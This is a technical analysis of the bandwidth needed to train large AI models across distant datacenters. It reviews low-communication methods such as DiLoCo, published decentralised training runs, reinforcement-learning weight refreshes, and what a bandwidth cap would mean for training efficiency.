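The capacity is large enough to make data-parallel training across sites plausible. Epoch AI estimates that the Fairwater site in Atlanta can train at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. With batches of 100 million tokens and communication perfectly overlapped with computation, two such sites would need 16 terabits per second for a dense model. They would need about 290 terabits per second for a mixture-of-experts model with 18 times as many total as active parameters. If one link could carry most of the 400 terabits per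 second, Microsoft would not need DiLoCo or a similar method.

### What spending on fibre reveals

Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, says in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its datacenters. He sees Microsoft's and OpenAI's actions as a sign that they have worked out how to train across several datacenters.

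The deals suggest that Microsoft expects a lot of traffic between its sites. But the same cables can carry cloud customers' data, backups and the output of finished models, so the total doesn't show how much bandwidth Microsoft wants for training.

A developer's decision to buy fast links between sites doesn't show how badly training would go on slower ones. Fibre is cheap compared with chips, so a developer would buy it even to avoid a small loss. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan, the datacenters and racks would cost about $240 billion, while the network would cost about $4 billion including transceivers. If a low-communication method wasted only 6% of the compute, as DiLoCo did with four well-tuned copies, the waste would be worth about $14 billion, so the developer would save money by laying the fibre. Under a legal cap on bandwidth, the developer would not have that option and would have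 to accept the 6% loss.

Installed capacity is also a poor guide to what companies need, since spare fibre adds little to the cost of digging a new route.

Companies are trying to build giant single sites even though these are hard to power. This might be because training loses efficiency when it is spread across distant sites, as Transformer concludes. But a single campus is also simpler to run, and companies might prefer one for that reason even if training across sites lost almost no efficiency.

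### Slow links

Five pre-training runs over slower links show more clearly how low-communication methods work in practice. The earliest is INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained with DiLoCo on three continents (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, 2024). The company's later model, described in *INTELLECT-2* (2025), used reinforcement learning, which has different bandwidth needs. In *Covenant-72B* (2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues used SparseLoCo to train a model seven times as large as INTELLECT-1, with participants who could join and leave freely. They also tested Consilience 40B, which Nous Research trained with DeMo.

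Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B mostly on consumer GPUs, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora*. In the fifth run, Google DeepMind tested Decoupled DiLoCo with a 12-billion-parameter model.

| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Participants | Link speed | Method | Utilisation | Comparison with a single site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 12 billion parameters | Not given | 8 learners in four US regions | 2–5 Gbit/s | Decoupled DiLoCo | Not given | Speed only |
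| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 nodes on three continents | 0.5–4 Gbit/s | DiLoCo, H = 100, 8-bit updates | 83–96% | None |
| Covenant-72B, 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 peers, locations not given | 0.5 Gbit/s down, 0.11 up (as stated) | SparseLoCo, H = 30 | 94.5% | None |
| Pluralis-8B, 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 61 contributors at a time, plus the company's own machines | At least 0.2 Gbit/s, median 0.7 | Model split between nodes | 54% (GPU activity) | Loss, for the first 45% of the run |
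| Consilience 40B, 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Not given | Not given | DeMo | Not given | None |

The compute figures for Covenant-72B and Consilience 40B are estimates, based on six FLOP per parameter per token.

#### INTELLECT-1

Each INTELLECT-1 node had eight H100 GPUs and took 38 minutes to complete 100 steps. The nodes then exchanged updates, which took a median of 103 seconds when all nodes were in the United States, 382 seconds when some were in Europe, and 469 seconds when some were also in Asia. The nodes did not compute during the exchange, so utilisation was 96%, 86% and 83%, as the formula for plain DiLoCo predicts.

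The exchanges also ran below the links' rated speeds. With 8-bit updates and 14 nodes in a ring, each node sends about 150 gigabits. Sending that in 469 seconds works out to an average of 0.32 gigabits per second, although even the slowest links were supposed to carry 0.5. Jaghouar and colleagues found that fast connections sometimes slowed for no apparent reason, and some global exchanges took twice as long as the median. Their software kept measuring the links and rearranged the ring to avoid the slowest ones. An analyst who uses the rated speed of an internet connection will probably overestimate utilisation.

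The 83% figure also excludes some delays. Whenever a node joined, the others stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model. When four of the 12 nodes dropped out at once, the team went back to a saved copy of the model. The run took 42 days. Fourteen nodes running continuously at 36% of their peak speed, the rate measured in global training, could have finished in about 17. Much of the difference is probably due to having fewer nodes, since the run began with only four.

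Jaghouar and colleagues compared INTELLECT-1 only with models that other developers had trained on different data. Meta's LLaMA-7B, which has fewer parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens, did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (78.2 against 72.3), but worse on MMLU (35.1 against 37.5). Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period with similar training compute. These comparisons make a disastrous loss of quality unlikely, but they could easily miss a loss of 20% or even 50% of the compute.

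#### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B's participants each contributed at least eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs and earned rewards through a blockchain. They alternated 20 minutes of training with about 70 seconds of exchanging updates, which gives the reported utilisation of 94.5%. In each exchange, a participant sent 64 of every 4,096 values. Each value sent took 14 bits, two for the value itself and 12 for its position. Lidin and colleagues report 146-fold compression, which is correct relative to 32-bit numbers but falls to 73-fold relative to 16-bit numbers.

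The reported link speeds are too slow for the reported 70-second pause. At this compression, one update for a 72-billion-parameter model is about 15.8 gigabits. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second would take 143 seconds, about twice as long as the pause. Each peer also had to download the updates of the other 19, which would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. Downloading them in 70 seconds would require more than 4 gigabits per second. The numbers would roughly agree if the speeds were in mega*bytes* per second, which would make the links eight times as fast.

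At the stated link speed, utilisation would have been only 62% to 67%, depending on whether peers could upload and download at the same time. Lidin and colleagues compare the run with INTELLECT-1, whose pauses were several times longer, but part of that difference is therefore due to INTELLECT-1's slower links. Better compression also explains some of the improvement, since sending 72 billion parameters at 8 bits each would have taken far longer on either network.

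Slow computing also makes the utilisation figure look better, because the same pause would have taken up a larger share of the run if the GPUs had worked faster. Thirty steps in 20 minutes is about 24% of the peak speed of eight B200s, while INTELLECT-1's nodes reached 36% to 41% of their peak. Every peer had a fixed 20 minutes, so those that finished early may have spent part of that time idle.

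The best available comparison for Covenant-72B's quality is K2, a 65-billion-parameter model that the LLM360 project trained in a conventional cluster with about 15% more compute. Covenant-72B averaged 69.6% on seven benchmarks, and K2 averaged 69.3%. LLaMA-2-70B, trained with about 75% more compute than Covenant-72B, averaged 71.3%.

This is encouraging, but the models were also trained on different data. Covenant-72B finished its training on a higher-quality mixture, including instruction examples, which could have hidden a substantial loss in performance from the training method. Lidin and colleagues concede that the comparisons were not fully controlled. They attribute their model's lower scores on some tests mainly to differences in data and training recipes, but these differences could also explain its higher scores on others.

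A changing group of peers also made the run harder to manage. When fewer peers than expected took part, the team held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to extend the run. Later, when progress slowed, they cut the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped. A company using its own sites would have much less trouble with participants leaving, but it might still have to adjust the outer optimizer during a long run.

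#### Consilience 40B

Consilience 40B had the weakest result in the group. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, it scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on all seven benchmarks, despite using almost five times as much compute. Its MMLU score was 24%, about the same as guessing.

Something other than DeMo may explain Consilience 40B's poor results. The model used a different mixture of data, and Lidin and colleagues describe its training as ongoing. They tested the model from its first run, which may not have had the final phase on better data that improved the others. Separating these causes would require a data-parallel run on the same text. But the result shows that training a large model over the internet for a trillion tokens doesn't guarantee a good model.

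#### Pluralis-8B

Most consumer GPUs cannot hold a model of this size during training, so Pluralis divided it into seven stages and gave each machine only one. The machines therefore had to pass intermediate results to one another for every small batch and also keep copies of the same stage aligned. Pluralis redesigned the model to make the intermediate results about 100 times smaller. It kept the copies aligned by averaging 5% of their weights every 20 steps, in the background.

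The system processed 4.2 tokens for each teraFLOP (10¹² FLOP) of rated computing capacity, 63% of the rate in a conventional H100 cluster training a similar model. The slow links do not explain the whole difference, because the GPUs were also of several types, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and Pluralis kept spare machines in the middle stages so that departures would not stall the run. In those stages, a typical transfer took about half as long as the computation it served.

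Avraham and colleagues also trained a reference model on the same data in a reliable cluster, using the same compressed design and partial averaging as Pluralis-8B. Its loss was slightly lower than Pluralis-8B's, but they stopped training it after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Because both models used compression and partial averaging, the comparison measures the harm from unreliable and unequal machines but not any harm from these methods, which made training possible on slow links. Under a bandwidth cap, the harm from these methods matters most.

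#### Google DeepMind's 12-billion-parameter run

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* includes the clearest speed comparison for a slow link. Training with one learner in the Midwest, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and three in the West was about as fast as training by the same method with all eight in one datacenter. Douillard gives the bandwidth between the regions as 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

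The exchange of each fragment fitted within a single training step. At 16 bits per weight, one of 24 fragments of a 12-billion-parameter model is about 8 gigabits, which takes 4 seconds to send at 2 gigabits per second and 1.6 seconds at 5. Unless the team compressed the updates, the steps must have lasted at least that long, and learners with shorter steps would have needed more bandwidth.

The team published quality results only for other models.

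#### Supercomputers in three countries

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a smaller run from October 2026, which trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model across three public research computers: LUMI in Finland, Frontier in the United States and Snellius in the Netherlands. Each site trained on its own part of the data, and sites could join late or leave on schedule. The paper includes a comparison with centralised training, which is unusual, but the model is too small for the results to show much about how large models would fare.

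### Missing controls and small sites

None of these runs includes a measured effective-compute multiplier, so an analyst can only estimate one by combining a run's speed with quality results from elsewhere. For Covenant-72B, the nearest controlled test is the 2-billion-parameter SparseLoCo run by Sarfi and colleagues, which used 16 copies of the model. The gap between that run and data-parallel training converts to a quality factor of about 0.84 on the scaling curve from Charles and colleagues. Multiplying this by Covenant-72B's reported utilisation of 94.5% gives an estimated multiplier of about 0.79.

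Rounding in the published loss values alone means the true figure could be anywhere between 0.72 and 0.86. The estimate also assumes that a 72-billion-parameter model loses the same share of compute as a 2-billion-parameter one, which nobody has tested.

The published runs probably went better than the average multi-site run. A company that abandons a run has little reason to write a report, and several of these developers are promoting their own training networks. The INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B reports do describe setbacks, but both runs ended well enough to publish.

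The slow-link runs are also much smaller than those of large developers. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute in decentralised runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

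The 2026 runs in the table fall below that trend. Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest collaborative run of its kind, but its compute is within the range Epoch AI gave for earlier runs, 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Pluralis-8B used less than a tenth of Covenant-72B's compute.

Epoch AI expects chip supply to limit decentralised developers more than bandwidth will. The largest active network it found could train at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 1/300 the speed of a site like Fairwater Atlanta. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A 100-day training run at that peak would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4-generation models. Based on such examples, Epoch AI thinks decentralised networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold.

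A company with a few very large sites has many more chips at each end of the link than Covenant-72B's peers did. Those peers took 20 minutes to complete 30 steps because most had only about eight GPUs. A site with 8,000 of the same GPUs, used equally well, would finish those steps in 1.2 seconds. If the exchange still took 70 seconds, the GPUs would be computing less than 2% of the time.

Batches larger than Covenant-72B's 8 million tokens would help only up to the critical batch size, and a larger dense model would not help at all. The high utilisation of the slow-link runs therefore does not mean that large sites could train equally well over the same connections.

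## Bandwidth needs of reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Besides pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. They also use existing models to write synthetic data for new models to train on. Both consist largely of generating text, which many sites can do without exchanging data at each step, so a bandwidth cap slows them much less than it slows pre-training.

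### What crosses the link

A round of reinforcement learning goes as follows:

1. The model writes many attempts at a set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or software bugs. Developers call these attempts rollouts.
2. A program scores each attempt, for example by checking the answer or running tests.
3. The trainer, a group of chips that updates the weights, makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.
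4. The generating chips receive the new weights and start the next round.

Suppose site A updates the weights and site B generates. A sends weights to B, and B sends tokens and scores back. Several generating sites would need nothing from each other. The weights make up most of the traffic:

required bandwidth per generating site = total parameters × bits per weight ÷ time between refreshes

Refreshing the weights of a trillion-parameter model every ten minutes, at 8 bits per parameter, requires 8 trillion bits ÷ 600 seconds, or about 13 gigabits per second. If two sites pre-trained the same model with 16-bit gradients and five-second steps, they would need 3,200 gigabits per second to finish each exchange within a step, 240 times as much.

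The formula assumes that each site receives one copy and passes it on internally. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) compared this with having every machine download its own copy from cloud storage. With eight generating machines, separate downloads send up to eight times as much data across the link. They were only slightly slower in the paper's tests, because each machine had its own connection of up to 5 gigabits per second. The slowdown would be much larger under a cap shared by the whole site.

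The returned text needs much less bandwidth than the weights. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes rounds of about 1,500 seconds with 4,096 attempts of at most 65,536 tokens each. If every attempt reached that limit, and each token needed 32 bits for its identity and 32 for its probability, the traffic would average 11 megabits per second. Sending the model's 106 billion weights once per round, at 16 bits each, would take 1.1 gigabits per second, about 100 times as much.

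Return traffic can be much larger for mixture-of-experts models. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model with 1.04 trillion parameters, describes returning a record of which experts processed each token in every layer, so that the trainer can use the same ones. For a model with 60 such layers and eight experts per token, storing each choice in 16 bits adds 7,680 bits per token. The 11 megabits per second would grow to about 1.4 gigabits per second before any compression, so it is worth checking for such records before dismissing the return traffic.

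### Synthetic data needs one copy of the weights

When a finished model generates training text, its weights don't change, so each site needs only one copy. Sending a trillion 8-bit weights over a link of 1 gigabit per second takes 2.2 hours. After that, only text has to cross the link.

Senghaas and colleagues trained INTELLECT-3 on about 217 billion tokens of mostly model-written examples before reinforcement learning. At 32 bits per token, the examples take up about 870 gigabytes, which the same link could carry in less than two hours.

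Sites that generate data can be very small. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect split a model between machines for SYNTHETIC-2, a project that generated data on a decentralised network. A large site can hold a complete copy of the model, so it would not need to split it.

### Generating with slightly old weights

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the generating chips wait for each new version of the weights. Asynchronous reinforcement learning lets them keep working with an old version while the new one is on its way. Epoch AI says that the version in use is often two to five steps behind the trainer's. A slower link makes the generated text more out of date:

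staleness in rounds ≈ (time to send the weights + time to generate and check a batch) ÷ time per round

*INTELLECT-2* reports all three times for a 32-billion-parameter model. Prime Intellect's trainer sent 62 gigabytes of weights to generating machines around the world in 14 minutes on average, a rate of about 0.59 gigabits per second. In the main run, collecting a checked batch took another 29 minutes, and the trainer took 21 minutes per round. The formula gives a staleness of two rounds, which is the setting Prime Intellect used. The training chips were hardly ever idle.

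Sending the weights over a link a quarter as fast would take 56 minutes. The generating machines would have to skip some versions, and their text would be at least four rounds out of date.

Prime Intellect tested the effect of this delay on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With delays of up to four rounds, rewards rose as they did in synchronous training. But larger models were less stable in the company's other experiments, so this result may not hold for them.

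The tolerable delay also depends on the training algorithm. Senghaas and colleagues compared two algorithms at a delay of eight steps, and the rewards collapsed with one of them, GSPO. For INTELLECT-3 itself, they discarded any attempt generated using more than eight versions of the weights. They also ignored any token whose probability under the trainer's weights was less than half or more than five times its probability when generated.

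INTELLECT-3's generating chips switched to new weights partway through an attempt and then continued it, so a single attempt could include tokens from several versions of the model. This meant that newer weights generated the later tokens. It also kept the chips busy, because they didn't have to wait for the longest attempts to finish. Without switching mid-attempt, each round took more than twice as long.

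These limits are hard to compare because developers count steps differently. INTELLECT-2's trainer updated the weights eight times per round, so a delay of two rounds was about 16 updates. None of these tests converts staleness into lost effective compute, which in pre-training can be estimated from the loss.

### From INTELLECT-2 to Composer 2

INTELLECT-2 used 4 to 4.5 times as much compute for generation as for training, spread over more than 800 machines. It started from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, and raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics test from 76.6 to 78.8. There was no matching single-site run, so it is unclear whether decentralisation reduced the gain.

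Generation takes a large share of the chips for at least two reasons. According to Epoch AI, it requires less arithmetic per token than training, but the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. INTELLECT-2 also had to generate extra attempts because it discarded groups that all got the same score, which gave the trainer nothing to learn from. Jiang and colleagues cite a case in which generation took 87% of each round for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters.

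INTELLECT-3 was a larger run, but it used a single cluster, with 16 machines for training and 44 for generation. It therefore adds evidence about the effects of stale weights but not about those of slow links.

Composer 2 is a much larger test of reinforcement learning with distant clusters. Its generating clusters were in the United States and Europe, and none had a direct connection to the training cluster. After every training step, the trainer uploaded the changes in its weights to ordinary cloud storage, and each generating cluster downloaded them. Fireworks AI, which ran the generation, described refreshing 1 terabyte of weights in four clusters every five to ten minutes, in posts quoted by PulseAugur.

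A developer with fast links doesn't need such compression. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using separate groups of chips for training and generation. The groups share a fast network, and the trainer uses it to send updated weights directly to every generating chip.

### Sending only the weights that changed

Cursor could use cloud storage because most of the weights used for generation don't change from one step to the next. The trainer keeps 32-bit weights, but generation commonly uses copies rounded to a 16-bit format called BF16. Near 0.6, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.0039 apart. A typical reinforcement learning update changes a weight by about 0.000003, so a weight that starts exactly at a BF16 value would need about 650 updates in the same direction before it rounded to the next value.

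*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, an average of about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same at each step, and more than 98% stayed the same over eight steps. Jiang and colleagues found that 0.6% to 1.2% of the values changed per step in six other models, and about 2% changed in later steps of two of their runs.

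The trainer can send only the new values and their positions, and the generating site ends up with the same rounded weights as if it had received a full copy. This is lossless, unlike the compression used in pre-training. Miahi and Belilovsky used it to train 7-billion-parameter models over the public internet. Each refresh averaged 108 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes, a 130-fold reduction. They calculate that, with 50 seconds of computing between refreshes, 90% utilisation requires 0.2 gigabits per second instead of 20.

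Reported savings for trillion-parameter models vary. Cursor reports updates of "a handful of gigabytes". Fireworks AI reports an average update of 20.3 gibibytes, or 1.98% of a 1,024-gibibyte checkpoint. It also sends occasional full copies, so the total saving over 50 steps was about 94%, which is consistent with sending two full copies. The next table applies the Fireworks figures to the earlier example.

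| What the trainer sends every ten minutes | Average bandwidth per generating site |
|---|---|
| All weights at 16 bits | 27 Gbit/s |
| All weights at 8 bits | 13 Gbit/s |
| Changes, with occasional full copies | 0.8 Gbit/s |
| Changes only | 0.26 Gbit/s |

Jiang and colleagues timed refreshes between two cloud regions. For an artificial model with about a trillion parameters, sending a full copy took 87.5 minutes, while sending only the changed values took 2.5 to 5 minutes. They assumed that 3% to 5% of the values changed, more than in any of their real runs. They estimate that this saving would make a synchronous round 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast for Kimi K2. Generating the attempts takes hours, so waiting for full copies would waste only about a third of each round.

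Interrupted transfers don't necessarily harm training either. In a 50-step test with a 30-billion-parameter model, Jiang and colleagues shut down a group of generating chips during a refresh every five steps. The average reward was 0.41, the same as in uninterrupted runs with full copies.

The saving depends on small updates, so a higher learning rate would reduce it. But in Miahi and Belilovsky's tests, training became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005, so developers have little room to raise it. The method is unnecessary on fast links. Jiang and colleagues found that, with 32 training chips and a connection faster than about 200 gigabits per second, finding and packaging the changes took longer than sending everything.

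### How much of a run a cap can slow

The effect of restricted bandwidth on a whole training run depends on how a developer divides chip time between pre-training, reinforcement learning and data generation. Leading developers publish too little to calculate this split, and the evidence is mostly indirect.

SemiAnalysis says OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that the gains over 18 months came from later training alone. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor spent more compute on reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5, an earlier version of its model, than had gone into pre-training the base model. That report is second-hand and covers one specialised model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, however, reports that extra training for the early reasoning models for a time brought comparable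 gains at "a tiny fraction of the cost" of pre-training.

Epoch AI expects much of the compute in its hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster to go to synthetic data and reinforcement learning instead of pre-training, but it gives no percentages.

Reinforcement learning's share of a run's arithmetic also understates its share of chip time. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% in pre-training. At the midpoints of those ranges, if a run's arithmetic were split equally between the two, reinforcement learning would take two thirds of the chip time.

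If a cap affects only pre-training, the multiplier for the whole run is roughly

overall multiplier = 1 ÷ (p ÷ m + 1 − p)

where p is the share of chip time that pre-training would take without a cap, and m is the effective-compute multiplier for pre-training. The shares in the table are illustrations, chosen to cover a wide range.

| Pre-training's share of chip time | m = 0.7 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.1 |
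|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.36 |

A severe cap still greatly reduces training efficiency when pre-training is a small part of the run, if the developer spreads pre-training over slow links. A developer with two equal sites could instead pre-train at one, for a multiplier of 0.5 in that phase, and use the other to generate data or run reinforcement learning on an earlier model. The cap would then delay the new model without wasting many chips.

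Developers also have plenty of other work for a spare site. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for less than half of research and development compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest presumably goes to experiments small enough to run at one site.

### When one site cannot make all the updates

So far, one site has made all the weight updates. The trainer used roughly 18% of the compute in INTELLECT-2 and 27% in INTELLECT-3. At those shares, one site could handle the training for a run spread across up to five equal sites with INTELLECT-2's split, or three with INTELLECT-3's. With more sites, the developer would have to spread the trainer over several of them or use a larger share of the compute for generation.

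Spreading the trainer across datacenters brings back some of the problems of pre-training. Miahi and Belilovsky tested DiLoCo with four trainers, training models of up to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In most cases the results were close to those of data-parallel training, but the trainers had to synchronise every four to eight steps. The generating chips received new weights only when the trainers synchronised, so with longer intervals they produced attempts using weights that were too old. In pre-training, developers have used intervals of 30 to 100 steps or more.

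PULSELoCo sends only changes large enough to alter a rounded weight and saves the rest for later exchanges. It matched DiLoCo's final scores. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it shrank an update from 30.5 gigabytes of 32-bit values to 1.77 gigabytes, a 17-fold reduction, though the reduction is only about ninefold relative to 16-bit values. With an exchange every 50 seconds, 90% utilisation required 2.6 gigabits per second, 13 times the bandwidth needed to refresh the weights on the generating chips.

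Suppose the update's size grew in proportion to model size, and two trainers made eight updates to a trillion-parameter model every ten minutes. If communication did not overlap with computation, 90% utilisation would require about 28 gigabits per second with PULSELoCo, compared with about 1,900 for data-parallel training with 16-bit gradients. A cap of a few gigabits per second would slow the updates considerably, though the same link could easily carry compressed refreshes to a site that only generates text.

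## How faster chips and larger sites change the bandwidth needed

Published bandwidth figures for multi-site training can differ by a factor of more than a million and still both be right, because they are based on different training methods and clusters of very different speeds. In simulations by Douillard and colleagues, Streaming DiLoCo kept chips busy 95% of the time on links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, for models with up to 100 billion parameters. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run needs links of 6 petabits per second.

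### Rescaling a published figure

With an interval of 100 steps and 4-bit updates, the average traffic of the 10-gigawatt run falls to 0.6 terabits per second. If exchanges fully overlapped with training, as Streaming DiLoCo allows, a link of that speed, a ten-thousandth of the original 6 petabits per second, would be enough. The longer interval reduces the required bandwidth by a factor of 100 and the lower precision by a factor of 4. Most of the remaining reduction comes from spreading the exchange over the whole running time instead of 5% of it.

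0.6 terabits per second is still 120 to 600 times the published range. In the simulations, a model with 100 billion parameters took 4.9 seconds per step, almost exactly as long as a step in the 10-gigawatt run. The larger run's steps are that short only because its cluster is so fast, and it has to send 720 times as many parameters in the same time.

Douillard and colleagues also simulated the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. With Streaming DiLoCo, 4 gigabits per second was enough for nearly full utilisation, compared with about 1 terabit per second for data-parallel training. The table compares this simulation with the 10-gigawatt run. The cluster speed for DeepSeek-V3 is an estimate based on the simulated step time and Epoch AI's figure for the largest batch used.

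| | DeepSeek-V3 | 10-gigawatt run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved FLOP per second | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 5.5 × 10²¹ | × 7,900 |
| Tokens per batch | 63 million | 1.1 billion | × 17 |
| Step time | 20 seconds | 4.8 seconds | ÷ 4 |
| Average traffic (H = 100, 4 bits) | 1.3 Gbit/s | 600 Gbit/s | × 450 |

The two models have a similar ratio of total to active parameters, so the increase in traffic is roughly the increase in speed divided by the increase in batch size. In general,

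average bandwidth = bits per value × (total ÷ active parameters) × achieved FLOP per second ÷ (6 × tokens per batch × H)

To apply a published figure to a larger run, an analyst therefore needs to know how fast the original cluster was and how large its batches were, as well as the number of parameters.

The minimum is 0.6 terabits per second. This assumes that traffic is perfectly even and that the sites can add 4-bit updates together as they pass around the ring without using more bits. If every site had to receive every other site's update separately, each link would carry 11 updates in each direction, or about 6.6 terabits per second.

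*A Look Into Training Large Language Models on Next Generation Datacenters* (Gherghescu, Dumitru and colleagues, 2024) estimates the bandwidth needed to train a dense model with 100 trillion parameters, split between two datacenters on opposite coasts of the United States. Exchanging gradients in 100 milliseconds would take 14 terabits per second, which the paper doubles to leave room for other traffic. This estimate looks low unless the step time is taken into account.

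At the paper's assumed 4 bits per value, the whole gradient is about 400 terabits, and sending it in that time would require 4 petabits per second. The paper's bandwidth figure is close to what one of the model's 224 layers would need. It appears to be based on the sites sending each layer's gradient while the chips spend 290 milliseconds working on the next layer. The backward pass alone would then take over a minute.

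### What raises the requirement and what lowers it

The bandwidth needed rises in direct proportion to chip speed. Epoch AI based its 10-gigawatt run on racks available in 2025, but a cluster of that size would probably use newer ones. If the newer racks did twice as much computing per watt and the batch size stayed the same, the run would need 1.2 terabits per second instead of 0.6. Adding chips to a site has the same effect.

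Larger batches, longer intervals between synchronizations and lower precision all reduce the bandwidth needed, but none can easily offset the increase from a cluster thousands of times as fast. The critical batch size grows only with about the square root of the amount of training data, and the batch in the 10-gigawatt run is already 17 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

To fit the 10-gigawatt run into 5 gigabits per second with 4-bit updates, the sites could exchange each weight only once every 12,000 steps, which is once every 16 hours, or about 150 times in the whole run. In the tests by Koneputugodage and colleagues, an interval of only 1,000 steps noticeably harmed models with 600 million parameters or more.

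The precision of the updates also can't be reduced much further. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* includes a test of a 2-billion-parameter model in which 4-bit updates raised the validation loss by only 0.09% compared with 16-bit updates. With 2-bit updates, the loss rose by 32%. Even the better 2-bit schemes that Thérien and colleagues tested would only halve the traffic compared with 4-bit updates.

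### The square-cube law

The simulations by Douillard and colleagues suggest that larger models can need less bandwidth, which they attribute to the "square-cube law" of distributed training. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) named this law after the principle that an object's volume grows faster than its surface area. The paper applied it to pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds some of a model's layers and passes its results to the next machine.

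In the simplest example, each machine multiplies two n-by-n matrices, then sends the result. The multiplication takes about n³ operations, but the result contains only n² numbers. Doubling n multiplies the computing by eight and the data sent by four, so a machine running at the same speed needs half the bandwidth.

The bandwidth needed falls as a model gets wider or deeper only if the machines stay equally fast, a condition Avraham and colleagues state as "at fixed accelerator speed". But developers of frontier models usually enlarge the cluster along with the model, because training would otherwise take far too long.

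If a developer doubles both the width and the depth of a model, it has eight times as many parameters. With the same number of training tokens per parameter, training takes 64 times as much computation. To finish in the same time, the cluster must be 64 times as fast and process eight times as many tokens per second. The model also passes twice as many numbers per token from one layer to the next, so a link between two sites that run consecutive pipeline stages must carry 16 times as much data per second.

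Splitting the 10-gigawatt run by layers would therefore not solve its bandwidth problem. The cluster processes about 230 million tokens per second. If the model's layers were 50,000 numbers wide (an illustrative figure) and each number took 16 bits, a link between stages would carry about 180 terabits per second in each direction. Data-parallel training with perfect overlap needs 240 terabits per second.

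The square-cube law doesn't help data-parallel training or DiLoCo, because the data they send grows as fast as the computation per token. Ryabinin and colleagues note that data-parallel training with the weights split among machines does not scale as well as pipelining.

*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) found that, inside clusters, chips spent more time waiting for data and utilisation fell as models grew from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

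The bandwidth requirement in the Streaming DiLoCo simulations falls for another reason. The table lists the requirement with 4-bit updates and an interval of 100 steps, alongside the average traffic calculated from model size and step time.

| Parameters | Step time | Fragments | Average traffic | Simulated need for 95% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.1 seconds | 8 | 0.4 Gbit/s | 2.0 Gbit/s |
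| 10 billion | 0.8 seconds | 16 | 0.5 Gbit/s | 1.4 Gbit/s |
| 100 billion | 4.9 seconds | 36 | 0.8 Gbit/s | 1.1 Gbit/s |

Average traffic doubles from the smallest model to the largest, but the required bandwidth falls because larger models have more layers, so the sites can divide them into more fragments and spread the traffic more evenly. At 100 billion parameters, the required bandwidth is already close to the average traffic, so spreading the traffic more evenly can reduce it only slightly further. The downward trend therefore can't be extrapolated to models with trillions of parameters.

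### Growth in chips, networks, fibre and sites

NVIDIA's chips and network cards have both improved quickly, though not always at the same rate. The figures below are for servers with eight GPUs and come from *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024).

| Server | 16-bit arithmetic (FLOP per second) | Network bandwidth in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| DGX-1 (V100) | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.4 Tbit/s |
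| DGX A100 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 Tbit/s |
| DGX H100 | 7.9 × 10¹⁵ | 3.2 Tbit/s |

From the V100 to the H100, arithmetic speed and network bandwidth both grew about eightfold, but from the A100 to the H100, arithmetic speed grew 3.2-fold and bandwidth only twofold. The GB200 chips in Epoch AI's plan each do 8-bit arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, but the racks still have one 400-gigabit port per chip. Gherghescu and colleagues assumed 800-gigabit cards for the same generation, which would nearly keep pace with the faster arithmetic.

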